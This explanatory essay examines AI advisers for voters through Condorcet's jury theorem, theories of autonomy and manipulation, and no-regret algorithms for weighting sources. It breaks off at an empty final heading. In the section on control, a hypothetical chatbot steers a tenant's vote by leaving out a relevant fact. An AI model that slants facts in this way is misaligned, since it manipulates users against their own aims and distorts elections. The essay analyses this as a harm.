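# AI advice to citizens: better choices, independent judgment and who decides

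## Majority votes, advice and control: the ideas needed

AI advice to citizens consists of the forecasts, assessments and recommendations that an AI system gives to a person deciding about a policy, a candidate or a vote. The person still makes the choice. Some citizens now ask chatbots for such advice, much as they might ask a well-read friend or look up a newspaper's endorsements. Two bodies of theory bear on whether this is good for them and for the elections they vote in: the mathematics of majority voting, which goes back to the eighteenth century, and the philosophy of autonomy and manipulation, which concerns what makes a decision a person's own.

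An undecided voter might ask a chatbot whether to support a half-cent rise in the city's sales tax to pay for new bus lines. A good answer probably improves that person's vote, and a bad one harms only that vote. But if a million voters ask the same chatbot, mistakes that would have varied from voter to voter and largely cancelled out in the count can all favor the same side. A bias in its answers too slight for any one voter to notice could then decide the result.

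### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument that majorities choose well comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann set out its modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Competence is the probability that a voter picks the better option. Independence means that one voter's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is right. If the voters are independent and all have the same competence, above one half, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. (The group should have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

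A further condition is sincerity, which means that people vote for the option they believe to be correct. The political theorists Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, use the theorem to argue that democracies tend to find the truth. Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020) names competence, independence and sincerity as the practical conditions of their argument. Sincerity can fail even among people who all want the right answer. For example, a juror on a panel of nine may believe the defendant is guilty, but reason that a single vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. Four competent colleagues would then believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than it first seemed, so the juror votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they unanimously acquit a defendant they all think is guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that this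 happens much, because in a large electorate the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a mild wish to vote honestly outweighs it.

With n voters of competence p, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The probability rises to 75% with eleven such voters and about 98% with 101, even though each voter is still right only 60% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted toward the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them come out wrong.

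Adding two voters helps because they are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. They change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote and both vote against it. The ratio of the probability that they correct a wrong majority to the probability that they overturn a right one is p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 to 1 for voters of 60% competence.

The same ratio drops below one when competence drops below one half, and adding voters then makes the majority less reliable. If each of 101 independent voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, far less often than a single voter chosen at random. So the theorem supports majority rule only where voters are right more than half the time, though in a large group a small margin is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*,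 a majority passes 80% reliability at 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, at 71 voters for 55%, at 1,771 for 51% and at 7,083 for 50.5%. In a city electorate, a small change in competence around 50% therefore greatly changes the majority's reliability, and an adviser that many people consult could push competence either way.

Philosophers have questioned both main premises. John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough, and David Estlund rejects the assumption that voters are competent. Unequal competence is also a problem, because enlarging a group can make it less reliable if the new members know much less than the existing ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that a large electorate is infallible, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

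A secret ballot does not guarantee the theorem's premise that votes are independent. Secrecy stops one vote from influencing another, but many voters may already have been influenced by the same news report, misleading statistic or framing of the question. Such shared influences usually make voters right or wrong together. A widely used chatbot is another influence of this kind, though some later versions of the theorem require only conditional independence, meaning that votes are independent once the shared influences are held fixed.

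### What a correct vote could be

All of this assumes that a correct option exists before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, which has the same title as their encyclopedia entry. For the bus measure, "correct" could refer to a matter of fact, such as whether the transit agency spent earlier tax money as it had promised. It could also refer to the policy's likely effects. Nobody knows on election day whether the new lines will reduce traffic within five years, but a forecast about it will turn out right or wrong. Or the correct vote could be the one that best serves the voter's own aims. A tenant without a car and a shopkeeper who fears losing customers to the next county may agree on every fact and forecast, and the correct vote in this sense may still be yes for one and no for the other.

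Critics of the theorem often reply that political questions have no true answers. This objection is strong for matters of taste and perhaps for some moral questions, but much weaker for the agency's spending record. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that the theorem does not depend on any strong theory of moral truth. A standard that a society has already worked out would be enough, as long as it does not depend on the vote in question. They think badly defined questions are a more common problem. The question in a presidential election may be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the same vote can be right on one reading and wrong on the other. Advice has the same problem. "Is this measure a good idea?" combines facts, forecasts and aims, and an answer that assumes one set of aims without saying so has settled part of the question before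 the voter has considered it.

Jury theorems also exist for correctness defined by voters' own aims. Suppose each person votes for the option they believe serves them best, and an option is collectively correct if it really is best for most of them. Under conditions much like Condorcet's, the majority can again become more reliable as the group grows, even though nobody is trying to find the common good. But this standard ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. A measure that saved 51 people a dollar each and took away the homes of the other 49 would be correct.

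In *Epistemic solidarity as a political strategy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2015) apply the idea to conflicts between a large group and a small, better-informed elite. The larger group can prevail by pooling information about its members' true interests and how to vote for them. Members need some confidence about who shares their interests, but they need to be only slightly better than chance at picking the option that promotes those interests. An AI adviser could help them reach that level of accuracy, but it could also reduce their accuracy below it, for example by presenting the elite's preferred option as the one that suits everybody.

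### Four senses of control

"The citizen stays in control" can refer to four different things, and advice may leave one intact while it damages another.

The plainest is the final say. Whoever marks the ballot has it, and no chatbot takes it away.

A second idea is influence, which is how much the choice changes when the advice changes. Suppose the adviser recommends yes to the same voter in one case and no in another, with everything else unchanged. The influence of the advice is the probability of a yes vote in the first case minus the probability of a yes vote in the second. It is zero for someone who ignores the adviser and one for someone who copies it. A voter can be strongly influenced without losing control. One who learns from a chatbot that the tax would expire after two years, checks this in the text of the measure and then changes sides has responded to a good reason. Someone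 who follows the bare recommendation is in a weaker position, because they would have followed a mistaken one just as readily.

Steering means moving people's choices toward an aim or leaning of the adviser that those people do not share. A company may choose the leaning deliberately, or the system may pick it up from the material it learned from, without anyone intending it.

Finally, retained judgment is the citizen's ability to judge without the adviser. It includes being able to weigh an argument, notice a poor answer, and reach a sensible view if the service is down on election day. People keep or lose this ability over years, so a single vote shows little about it.

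The bus measure shows how someone can keep the final say and still be steered. A tenant who rides the bus to work, and mainly wants a shorter journey, asks a chatbot about the measure. The chatbot makes five true statements about the cost to an average household, a delay in an earlier project, the agency's debt, the burden on small shops and how long the tax would last. It omits that one of the new lines would cut this tenant's journey by twenty minutes. The tenant thinks it over carefully and votes no, but would have voted yes if they had known this. The chatbot didn't lie or apply pressure, but its slanted selection of facts led the tenant to vote against their own aim.

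Even a small effect of this kind can change the result of a vote. If a million people vote on a measure that 52% would have supported, a slanted answer that moves 4 in every 100 voters from yes to no reduces support to 48%. The measure then fails, even though each voter had the final say over their own vote.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) similarly argues that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of choice while weakening the capacity to choose. Ji borrows "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for large, irreversible decisions that a person knowingly takes up as their own, rather than drifting into a future through inertia. The argument is conceptual and concerns careers and life plans, whereas a half-cent tax is a smaller matter that a later vote can repeal. But Ji also draws on research which found that professionals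 who work with algorithmic recommendations can rely on the system too much and judge less well, even while they keep formal authority. Requiring a human to make the final decision therefore protects the final say but may do nothing for retained judgment.

### Autonomy

Philosophers usually define autonomy as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. The outer side of autonomy consists of real options and the power to choose among them, including the final say. The inner side, whether the beliefs, values and reasons are the person's own, is harder to define because everybody's values come partly from parents, schools and neighbours. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed a procedural test, in which a desire is a person's own if that person would identify with it on reflection. Other philosophers also restrict the content of the desire, or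 require a minimum of self-respect. The procedural test is attractive for advice to voters because it leaves people's aims to them.

However, people can reflect only on what they know about. Jon Elster made a related point with the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides it never wanted them. People likewise adapt their preferences to the options available to them, and may sincerely endorse the result. The tenant in the example might well stand by the no vote after long reflection on the chatbot's five facts. This is a reason to treat retained judgment as part of autonomy, since someone with other ways of learning about the measure might find what the chatbot's answer left out.

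### Manipulation

What went wrong in such cases is often called manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) describes it as a way of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. Honest argument does that too, so a definition has to explain how manipulation differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Noggle in 2026) groups most explanations into three families, which locate the fault in bypassing reason, in trickery or in pressure.

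Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their account fits the omitted bus line well but fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, because the victims of those usually know what is going on. Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". For Claudia Mills, the manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a case of pressure in which a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. A chatbot that expressed disappointment at a user's politics would be doing something similar.

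Massimo Renzo's account comes closest to the tenant's situation. On Renzo's view, manipulators rely on their victim's reasoning and arrange matters so that it serves their own ends. The tenant reasoned well from the facts supplied, and the slant took effect through that reasoning. Renzo extends the account to benevolent cases, arguing that manipulating people toward a goal they already have still imposes an end on them, because it denies them the freedom to decide whether and how to pursue that goal. If an adviser exaggerated the benefits of the bus lines so that the tenant would vote yes, it would still be manipulating the tenant, although it would not be steering in the sense defined above, since the vote would serve the tenant's own aim.

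Sarah Buss has objected that all this has little to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulation does not take away its target's choice, but presupposes that the target will choose, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. One reply is that false beliefs make people worse at achieving their own ends, and that this is also a loss of autonomy. The two positions are partly about different things. Manipulated voters still have the final say, as Buss argues, but their false beliefs can lead them to vote against their own aims. For democratic advice, whether a vote serves the voter's aims matters at least as much as who has the final say, because hardly anyone proposes letting a chatbot vote on a citizen's behalf.

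No answer can be free of influence, because something has to come first. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if a surgeon reports 90% survival than if the surgeon reports 10% mortality, and the surgeon has to say something. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation meant to improve people's choices, conclude that deliberate framing is therefore not manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, a company's chatbot has to list facts in some order, but the company can refrain from choosing that order to influence an election.

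It is also unclear whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever most increases some target behaviour, such as votes for a certain candidate. It might end up using tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, or speak of manipulation in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, exerted with no regard for whether the method shows people reasons. The notion of steering is easier to apply here, because researchers need only compare where the advice moves people with where their own aims would lead them, without settling what, if anything, the system intends.

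### Competence against independence

A chatbot that refused every question about elections would steer nobody, but it would also leave voters no more competent than before. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess and withholding helpful counsel as the opposite vice. Discussion among citizens has long raised the same problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who deliberate share their sources, which usually makes each of them more competent but also makes their judgments more alike. In a discussion, though, each participant can contribute something the others lacked, whereas a single chatbot gives everyone the same additional source.

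The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems distinguishes statistical independence, which Condorcet's argument requires, from independence of reasoning, which is a form of autonomy. Neither implies the other. People who vote by tossing their own coins are statistically independent, though they have not reasoned at all. If people instead each think hard about the same misleading table, they reason for themselves but will tend to be wrong together. A chatbot can therefore erode the statistical independence that makes a majority reliable, even if it never manipulates anyone and its users weigh every answer with care.

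Suppose the 101 voters, each right 60% of the time, consult an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and all of them adopt its answer. Each voter is now right 80% of the time, but their votes are identical, so the majority is right exactly when the adviser is. The majority's reliability falls from 98% to 80%, and it would stay at 80% even with a million voters.

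## How an algorithm weights sources by their track record

One way for an AI adviser to be right 80% of the time is to combine predictions from many sources, such as public agencies, research institutes, parties and other AI models, and give more weight to those that have predicted well before. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name "prediction with expert advice". Their algorithms come with guarantees that hold even if some sources are biased or incompetent.

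The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, every source makes a prediction, and the algorithm combines the predictions using weights that add up to one. Once the outcome is known, each source and the algorithm itself receive a loss, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights for the next round.

The usual measure of success is regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single source that did best in hindsight. If the algorithm has lost 31 points after 100 rounds and the best source has lost 25, the regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero however the sources behave. This standard is demanding because nobody knows at the start which source will turn out best.

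### Why following the leader fails

The obvious rule is to follow whichever source has the smallest total loss so far. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, show that this often works well. The rule's regret is at most the number of times the leading source changes. If each source has a stable level of accuracy and one is better than the rest, the leader soon stops changing.

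The rule fails when the lead keeps changing. Suppose sources A and B answer yes-or-no questions and always disagree, and the follower chooses A whenever they are tied. A is wrong in the first round, so B takes the lead. B is wrong in the second, so they are tied again, and the pattern repeats. Because the follower always relies on the source that is about to be wrong, it makes T errors in T rounds, while each source makes only about T/2. The average regret stays at one half per round, however long the process runs.

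Something like this can happen without anyone plotting against the follower. If one economic institute forecasts well in upturns and another in downturns, each may gain the best track record just as the economy enters the phase it forecasts less well.

### Exponential weights

The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, shifts weight among sources gradually. All sources start with equal weight. After that, a source's weight is proportional to exp(−η × L), where L is its total past loss and η (eta) is a positive number called the learning rate.

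Suppose three sources predict whether city transport projects will finish on time. The transit agency always predicts "on time", a taxpayers' association always predicts "late", and a university's model varies. Let η be 0.69, so that each error halves a source's weight relative to the others. The algorithm's forecast is the combined weight of the sources that predict "on time". Its loss is the distance between that forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for "on time" and 0 for "late".

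| Project | Weights of agency, association, university | Their predictions | Combined forecast of "on time" | Outcome | Algorithm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | on time, late, on time | 67% | late | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | on time, late, late | 25% | late | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | on time, late, on time | 43% | on time | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | on time, late, on time | 60% | on time | 0.40 |

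The first project is late, so the weights of the agency and the university fall from one third to one sixth. Dividing all three weights by their new total of two thirds gives the agency and the university 0.25 each and the association 0.50. The association always predicts a delay, so it gains weight until the third project finishes on time. After the fourth project, the university has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. The algorithm has lost 1.89 points and the university, the best source, has lost 1, so the regret is 0.89.

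Exponential weights also work well with the two sources on which the follower failed. Neither source is ever more than one error ahead of the other, so their weights stay close to one half. Over 1,000 such rounds, with a suitable learning rate, the algorithm loses about 509 points, compared with 500 for each source and 1,000 for the follower.

The proof of the general guarantee tracks the sum W of exp(−η × L) over all N sources. Before the first round W equals N. After T rounds it is at least exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is the best source's total loss, because that source alone contributes this much. Meanwhile, each round in which the algorithm loses h multiplies W by at most exp(−ηh + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. If H is the algorithm's total loss, W therefore ends at no more than N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

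H − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which source is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single rounds, and a higher learning rate increases it. The two are equal when η is the square root of 8 ln N / T, and the bound then becomes

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

As de Rooij and colleagues note, this matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret, so no algorithm can guarantee much lower regret for every possible sequence of outcomes.

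With ten sources, the bound allows an average regret of about 0.20 per round after 30 rounds and 0.034 after 1,000. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, while going from ten sources to a hundred raises it by only 41%. After 30 rounds, the guarantee is still weak. If the best source had an average loss of 0.25, the algorithm could still lose 0.45 per round, only slightly less than the 0.50 lost by someone who answered "50%" to every question.

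The formula for η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. If that number is unknown, one can set η for a short run and restart with a run twice as long each time one ends, or adjust η after every round. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which applies the method to macroeconomic forecasts, explains that a very large η amounts to following the leader, while a very small one leaves the weights nearly equal. De Rooij and colleagues also designed an algorithm called FlipFlop, which alternates between following the leader and a cautious form of Hedge. Its regret is within a constant factor of the leader rule's regret when the data are easy, and it keeps Hedge's protection when they are not.

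### A guarantee relative to the best source

Even the best source may be poor. If ten institutes all assume that petrol will stay cheap and it doesn't, the algorithm can match the best of them and still give bad advice on the bus lines. The guarantee also covers only the total loss over all questions, so it does not protect a citizen who asks one question when the weights favor a source that is wrong.

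The problem is worse when outcomes arrive late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) shows that equal starting weights can work badly when the record is short. In one test, the first outcomes arrived only after 96 steps, so half the weight stayed on a source that would have raised the error by 65% if used alone. The proposed remedy is to run the algorithm on older data first and start from the weights it reaches. That may help with unemployment or inflation, which have long records. It is harder with new bus lines, because their effect on traffic may take five years to appear and a city may decide only a handful of comparable questions in that time.

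### Probabilities and verdicts

Hedge's guarantee applies to the weighted average of the sources' losses. When the loss is convex, the weighted average of their forecasts never has a higher loss than the weighted average of their losses, so the algorithm can publish the averaged forecast and the guarantee still holds. Suppose two equally weighted sources forecast an event at 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09.

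A yes-or-no verdict cannot fall between the sources' answers. Any fixed rule for turning weights into verdicts is predictable, so some sequence of outcomes makes it wrong every time. But if two sources always disagree, one of them must be right at least half the time, so the guarantee fails. The standard solution is to pick one source at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and adopt its verdict. The expected loss is then the weighted average of the sources' losses, and the guarantee holds again.

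A public adviser that worked this way could give two neighbours opposite verdicts on the same evidence. It could avoid choosing verdicts at random by publishing the combined probability and letting them decide.

*Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) studies a group that votes repeatedly under a fixed voting rule and gives more weight to members who supported good options in the past. The paper focuses on groups with a measurable common goal, such as engineers choosing a prototype or investors choosing companies. An adviser can use the same mathematics to weight its sources while citizens' own votes stay equal.

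Under weighted majority rule, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the result. If supporters of the better option hold slightly more than half the weight, the group loses nothing, but if a small shift puts the other side ahead, the group chooses the worse option and takes the full loss. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the weight in each round to one voter, drawn at random using Hedge's probabilities. For any voting rule, the regret then grows no faster than the square root of T ln n, where n is the number of voters.

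Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a deterministic voting rule has a deterministic no-regret weighting scheme only if it elects the same option whichever ranking the voters unanimously submit, which no reasonable rule does. The proof uses two rankings that would elect different options if submitted unanimously. Voter 1 submits the first ranking and all the others submit the second. Past rounds determine the weights, so an opponent can work out which option will win and assign it a loss of 1 and every other option a loss of 0. The group therefore loses T points in T rounds. In each round, however, at least one voter's ranking would have elected an option with no loss, so the individual losses of the n voters add up to at most n − 1. The best voter therefore loses at most T(n − 1)/n in total, and the group's regret is at least T/n. With ten voters, the average regret is at least 0.1 per round,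 however many rounds there are.

Randomness in the voting rule can also be enough, even if the weights depend only on past performance. It works for rules that score options by their position in each ranking and elect each option with a probability proportional to its score. With a large enough group, it fails for rules that always give the highest chance of winning to an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes.

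The proof assumes an opponent who knows the weights and can choose the outcomes. Nobody can choose next year's unemployment rate, so a deterministic scheme may still do well in ordinary cases, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every case.

### When only the chosen policy's outcome is known

So far every source has received a score in every round. But if voters reject the bus measure, nobody learns whether the new lines would have reduced traffic. Learning the result of only the chosen option is called bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine just played.

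The usual method corrects for the missing scores by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. Suppose the algorithm draws a source with probability 0.1, adopts its recommendation and suffers a loss of 0.6. It records a loss of 6 for that source and 0 for the others. Over many rounds these records average out to the true losses, but they vary far more, so learning is slower. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt the method to weighted voting and bound the total regret by √(2Tn ln n). For ten voters, this limits average regret to 0.21 per round over 1,000 rounds, about six times the limit with full feedback. Over only 30 rounds, the limit is above 1, the largest possible loss, and therefore provides no guarantee.

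The difference can matter in practice as well as in the worst case. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) tested both kinds of algorithm on choosing which small language model should draft text for a larger one to check. Hedge and its variants, which use scores for all the models, consistently did better than bandit algorithms.

An adviser can avoid part of the handicap by scoring forecasts as well as recommendations. If the bus measure passes, it can score every source that predicted the number of passengers, including those that opposed the measure. It still can't test forecasts about rejected policies.

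### When sources react to being followed

Ordinary regret compares the algorithm's losses with the best source's losses on the events that actually happened. It doesn't measure how things would have gone if the algorithm had followed that source all along. The outcomes could differ because a think tank gains a reason to slant its forecasts once they shape what an adviser tells a million voters. A forecast can also change the event it predicts. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past data may predict congestion on a network link, but the prediction stops being valid once operators use it to reroute traffic.

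Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret can be misleading when an algorithm's choices affect later losses, because the algorithm can achieve low regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that following source A in the first round causes every source to lose 1 point in every later round, while any other first choice leads to no losses. An algorithm that starts with A has zero regret because all the sources do equally badly afterwards, yet it would have lost nothing by starting with another source.

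They therefore propose policy regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus what it would have lost by following the best source from the start, counting the surroundings' reactions in both cases. In the example, policy regret is almost T. No algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret goes to zero if the surroundings can react to choices made arbitrarily long ago. Any algorithm makes some first choice with positive probability, and an opponent can punish that choice forever.

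The algorithm can do better if reactions to its choices fade after a fixed number of rounds. It can then repeat each choice for a block of rounds long enough for reactions to earlier choices to die out, and learn only from the block's average loss. Arora and colleagues prove that average policy regret then goes to zero, though more slowly. For a fixed list of options under bandit feedback, total policy regret grows with T to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. They extend the method to other measures, including swap regret, which matters when people with different aims use the same forecasts.

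An adviser might similarly update its weights once a year, to observe how sources behave under one set of weights before changing it. But that would give it even fewer rounds to learn from. It also wouldn't address lasting effects, such as an institute closing because the adviser had stopped citing it.

### Known accuracies and log-odds weights

Exponential weighting requires almost no assumptions about the sources. If their accuracies are already known and their errors are independent, there is a better formula. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that, for a choice between two options that are equally likely beforehand to be correct, the best possible rule is a weighted majority vote. A source that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that it is right.

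Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. The best rule chooses the option that makes the observed answers more probable. If the sources err independently, the ratio of the two probabilities is the product of the odds that each source on one side is right, divided by the same product for the other side. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, in which each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds.

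A source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds of five weaker sources that agree gives 7.6 to 1, so the strong source outvotes them, but six reach 11.4 to 1 and outvote it. A source that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the rule counts its answer as a vote for the opposite.

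Such a vote can be more accurate than its best member, whereas Hedge is only guaranteed to come close to the best source. If one source is right 80% of the time and three others are each right 70% of the time, the optimal rule follows the first unless the other three all disagree with it, and is right about 85% of the time.

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate each source's accuracy from its track record, and short records make these estimates unreliable. A source that has been right three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so its log-odds weight is infinite and its answer overrides all the others. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on estimates is best for all possible accuracies. For short records, they analyze a milder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With long enough records, log-odds weights based on estimated accuracies work nearly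 as well as those based on the true accuracies.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Suppose five sources are each right 60% of the time, and that all five are right in a third of cases and only two are right in the rest. The majority is then right just 33% of the time, while a source chosen at random is right 60% of the time. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues prove in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* that following a randomly chosen source is the best protection against the worst case when many equally accurate sources may be correlated in unknown ways. Guarding against the worst case is very cautious, and an adviser with data on which sources err together could do better.

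Weighting sources by their accuracy helps little when they make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this weighting on panels of language models that act as judges. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, weighting raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The gain could have been 22 points if the models' errors had been independent.

### Committees of language models

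*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) presents two algorithms for learning the best committee of models, not just the best single model. Regret therefore measures how far an algorithm falls short of the committee it would choose if it knew every model's accuracy. One algorithm gives each model an equal vote and drops models once it is confident that the committee does better without them. The other keeps all the models and repeatedly calculates the best unequal weights from optimistic estimates of their accuracy. Under the paper's assumptions, average regret goes to zero for both.

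The tests used up to nine small language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the weighted committee of nine reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a general-purpose learning algorithm used as a baseline. On commonsense questions, the equal-vote algorithm reached 81.0% with five candidate models, compared with 66.4% for another baseline.

The committee had a smaller advantage, if any, over the best single model, phi-4. On the mathematics problems, phi-4 alone scored 92.7%, the same as the committee. On the commonsense questions, the committee's apparent gain of two points may not be real. It comes from comparing the committee with phi-4's score of 78.9% in a separate test, but in another run, with three candidates, the best committee was a single model with an expected accuracy of 81.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a weighted committee of five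 scored 73.5%, about two points above phi-4 alone. A committee of nine should have reached 76.3% with ideal weights but scored only 67.5%, four points below phi-4 alone.

Liu and Etesami say that their guarantees hold even when the models' errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only each model's own accuracy. However, the formula for predicting a committee's accuracy multiplies the members' probabilities of being right or wrong, which is correct only if their errors are independent, so the committee that looks best by this formula may not be best in practice. In these tests, the algorithms were good at finding the strongest model and avoiding the weak ones, but combining it with other models brought little or no further gain.

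## The proposal to advise voters from politicians' track records

Spelda, Stritecky and Symons (2023), in *No-Regret Learning Supports Voters’ Competence*, propose advising voters with such an algorithm, using politicians, parties and other opinion leaders as its sources. The algorithm would score these sources on their predictions and weight them by past success. Every vote would still count equally, unlike in the scheme of Haghtalab and colleagues.

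The jury theorem suggests that a large electorate should choose well, but Spelda and colleagues base their proposal on the view that voters often elect dishonest or incompetent politicians. They blame this on voters' lack of competence. On some bitterly disputed issues, they argue, misinformation has pushed voters' chance of being right below one half, so that a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong. They do not estimate competence from data, so this diagnosis is still a hypothesis.

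According to *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025), reasonable and informed voters can also be incompetent when nobody misleads them, because evidence may reach them more easily in some situations than in others. Suppose half of all proposed dams are unsafe, each voter has a 40% chance of hearing about a fault if there is one, and nobody hears a false alarm. A voter who hears nothing should conclude that the dam is probably safe. But when a dam is unsafe, about 60% of voters hear nothing, so a majority approves it. Reducing the influence of dishonest politicians would not prevent this mistake, and a government of experts could make it too.

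Spelda and colleagues also define competence by whom voters follow, instead of by whether they pick the better option. Drawing on Goodin and Spiekermann, they ask whether the average voter is more likely than not to follow the "best responder", the politician who makes the best use of the available evidence. A competent voter in this sense has to know whose predictions to trust, but does not have to understand climate models.

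### Politicians as predictors

Spelda and colleagues distinguish four types of political actor:

- Best responders interpret scientific findings correctly and turn them into useful policies.
- Unreliable actors fail to keep up with complicated or fast-changing events, sometimes even when they have all the evidence they need.
- Deceivers seem legitimate until voters trust them, and then act against the evidence, for example by refusing to deal with an urgent problem.
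- Disinformers seek voters' trust without any record of success, and cover up their failures with more false information.

The algorithm does not require information about who belongs to which type. It uses the exponential weights described above. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adopted these weights as part of meta-induction, his term for predicting by weighting other predictors according to their past success. He developed it to answer David Hume's problem of why past success should be any guide to the future.

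The main reason for using these weights is to guard against deceivers, who could defeat a rule that always picks the politician with the best record by failing whenever it selects them. But the weights protect voters best when there are many small decisions, and a deceiver who wants power may need to fail only once. If a candidate predicts accurately for forty rounds, wins an election and then ignores the evidence for a four-year term, the algorithm will reduce the candidate's weight too late to help the voters who relied on it. A deceiver in office could also keep predicting correctly while doing nothing. Spelda and colleagues allow fact-checkers to score actions as well as statements, which would expose this behavior, but only after the election.

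### A leaderboard for sea level

Each issue would have its own leaderboard recording every participant's total loss. Spelda and colleagues take their main example from NASA's "Vital Signs of the Planet", a set of regularly measured climate indicators that includes carbon dioxide, global temperature and sea level. A politician who says that the sea is not rising is in effect predicting that the next measurement will show no rise. In each round, participants state how likely they think a rise is before the sea level is measured. The outcome is 1 if the sea level has risen by more than a set threshold and 0 if it has not.

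Suppose three parties take part and the sea rises in every round. If each point of loss halves a party's weight relative to the others, as in the earlier transport example, the leaderboard changes as follows.

| Party | Forecast of a rise | Loss after 4 rounds | Weight after 4 rounds | Weight after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.2 | 68% | 92% |
| B | 60% | 1.6 | 26% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 3.6 | 6% | 0.3% |

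The combined forecast of a rise starts at 55%, when all three parties have equal weight. It reaches 81% after four rounds and 92% after ten.

Spelda and colleagues suggest using fact-checks as scores, because most political statements do not forecast a measurement. A true statement would get a 1, a false one a 0, and a half-true one perhaps 0.5. The loss is the score's distance from 1, so a half-true statement has a loss of 0.5. They justify this by arguing that factual claims usually rest on an implicit prediction or generalization about the world.

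The scores are meaningful only if everyone on a leaderboard makes comparable statements in each round. Otherwise, a politician who repeated obvious truths could outscore one who took positions on difficult questions. Spelda and colleagues point out that the environment scoreboard on PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, does not meet this condition, so in its present form it could not supply the scores.

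### Turning weights into advice

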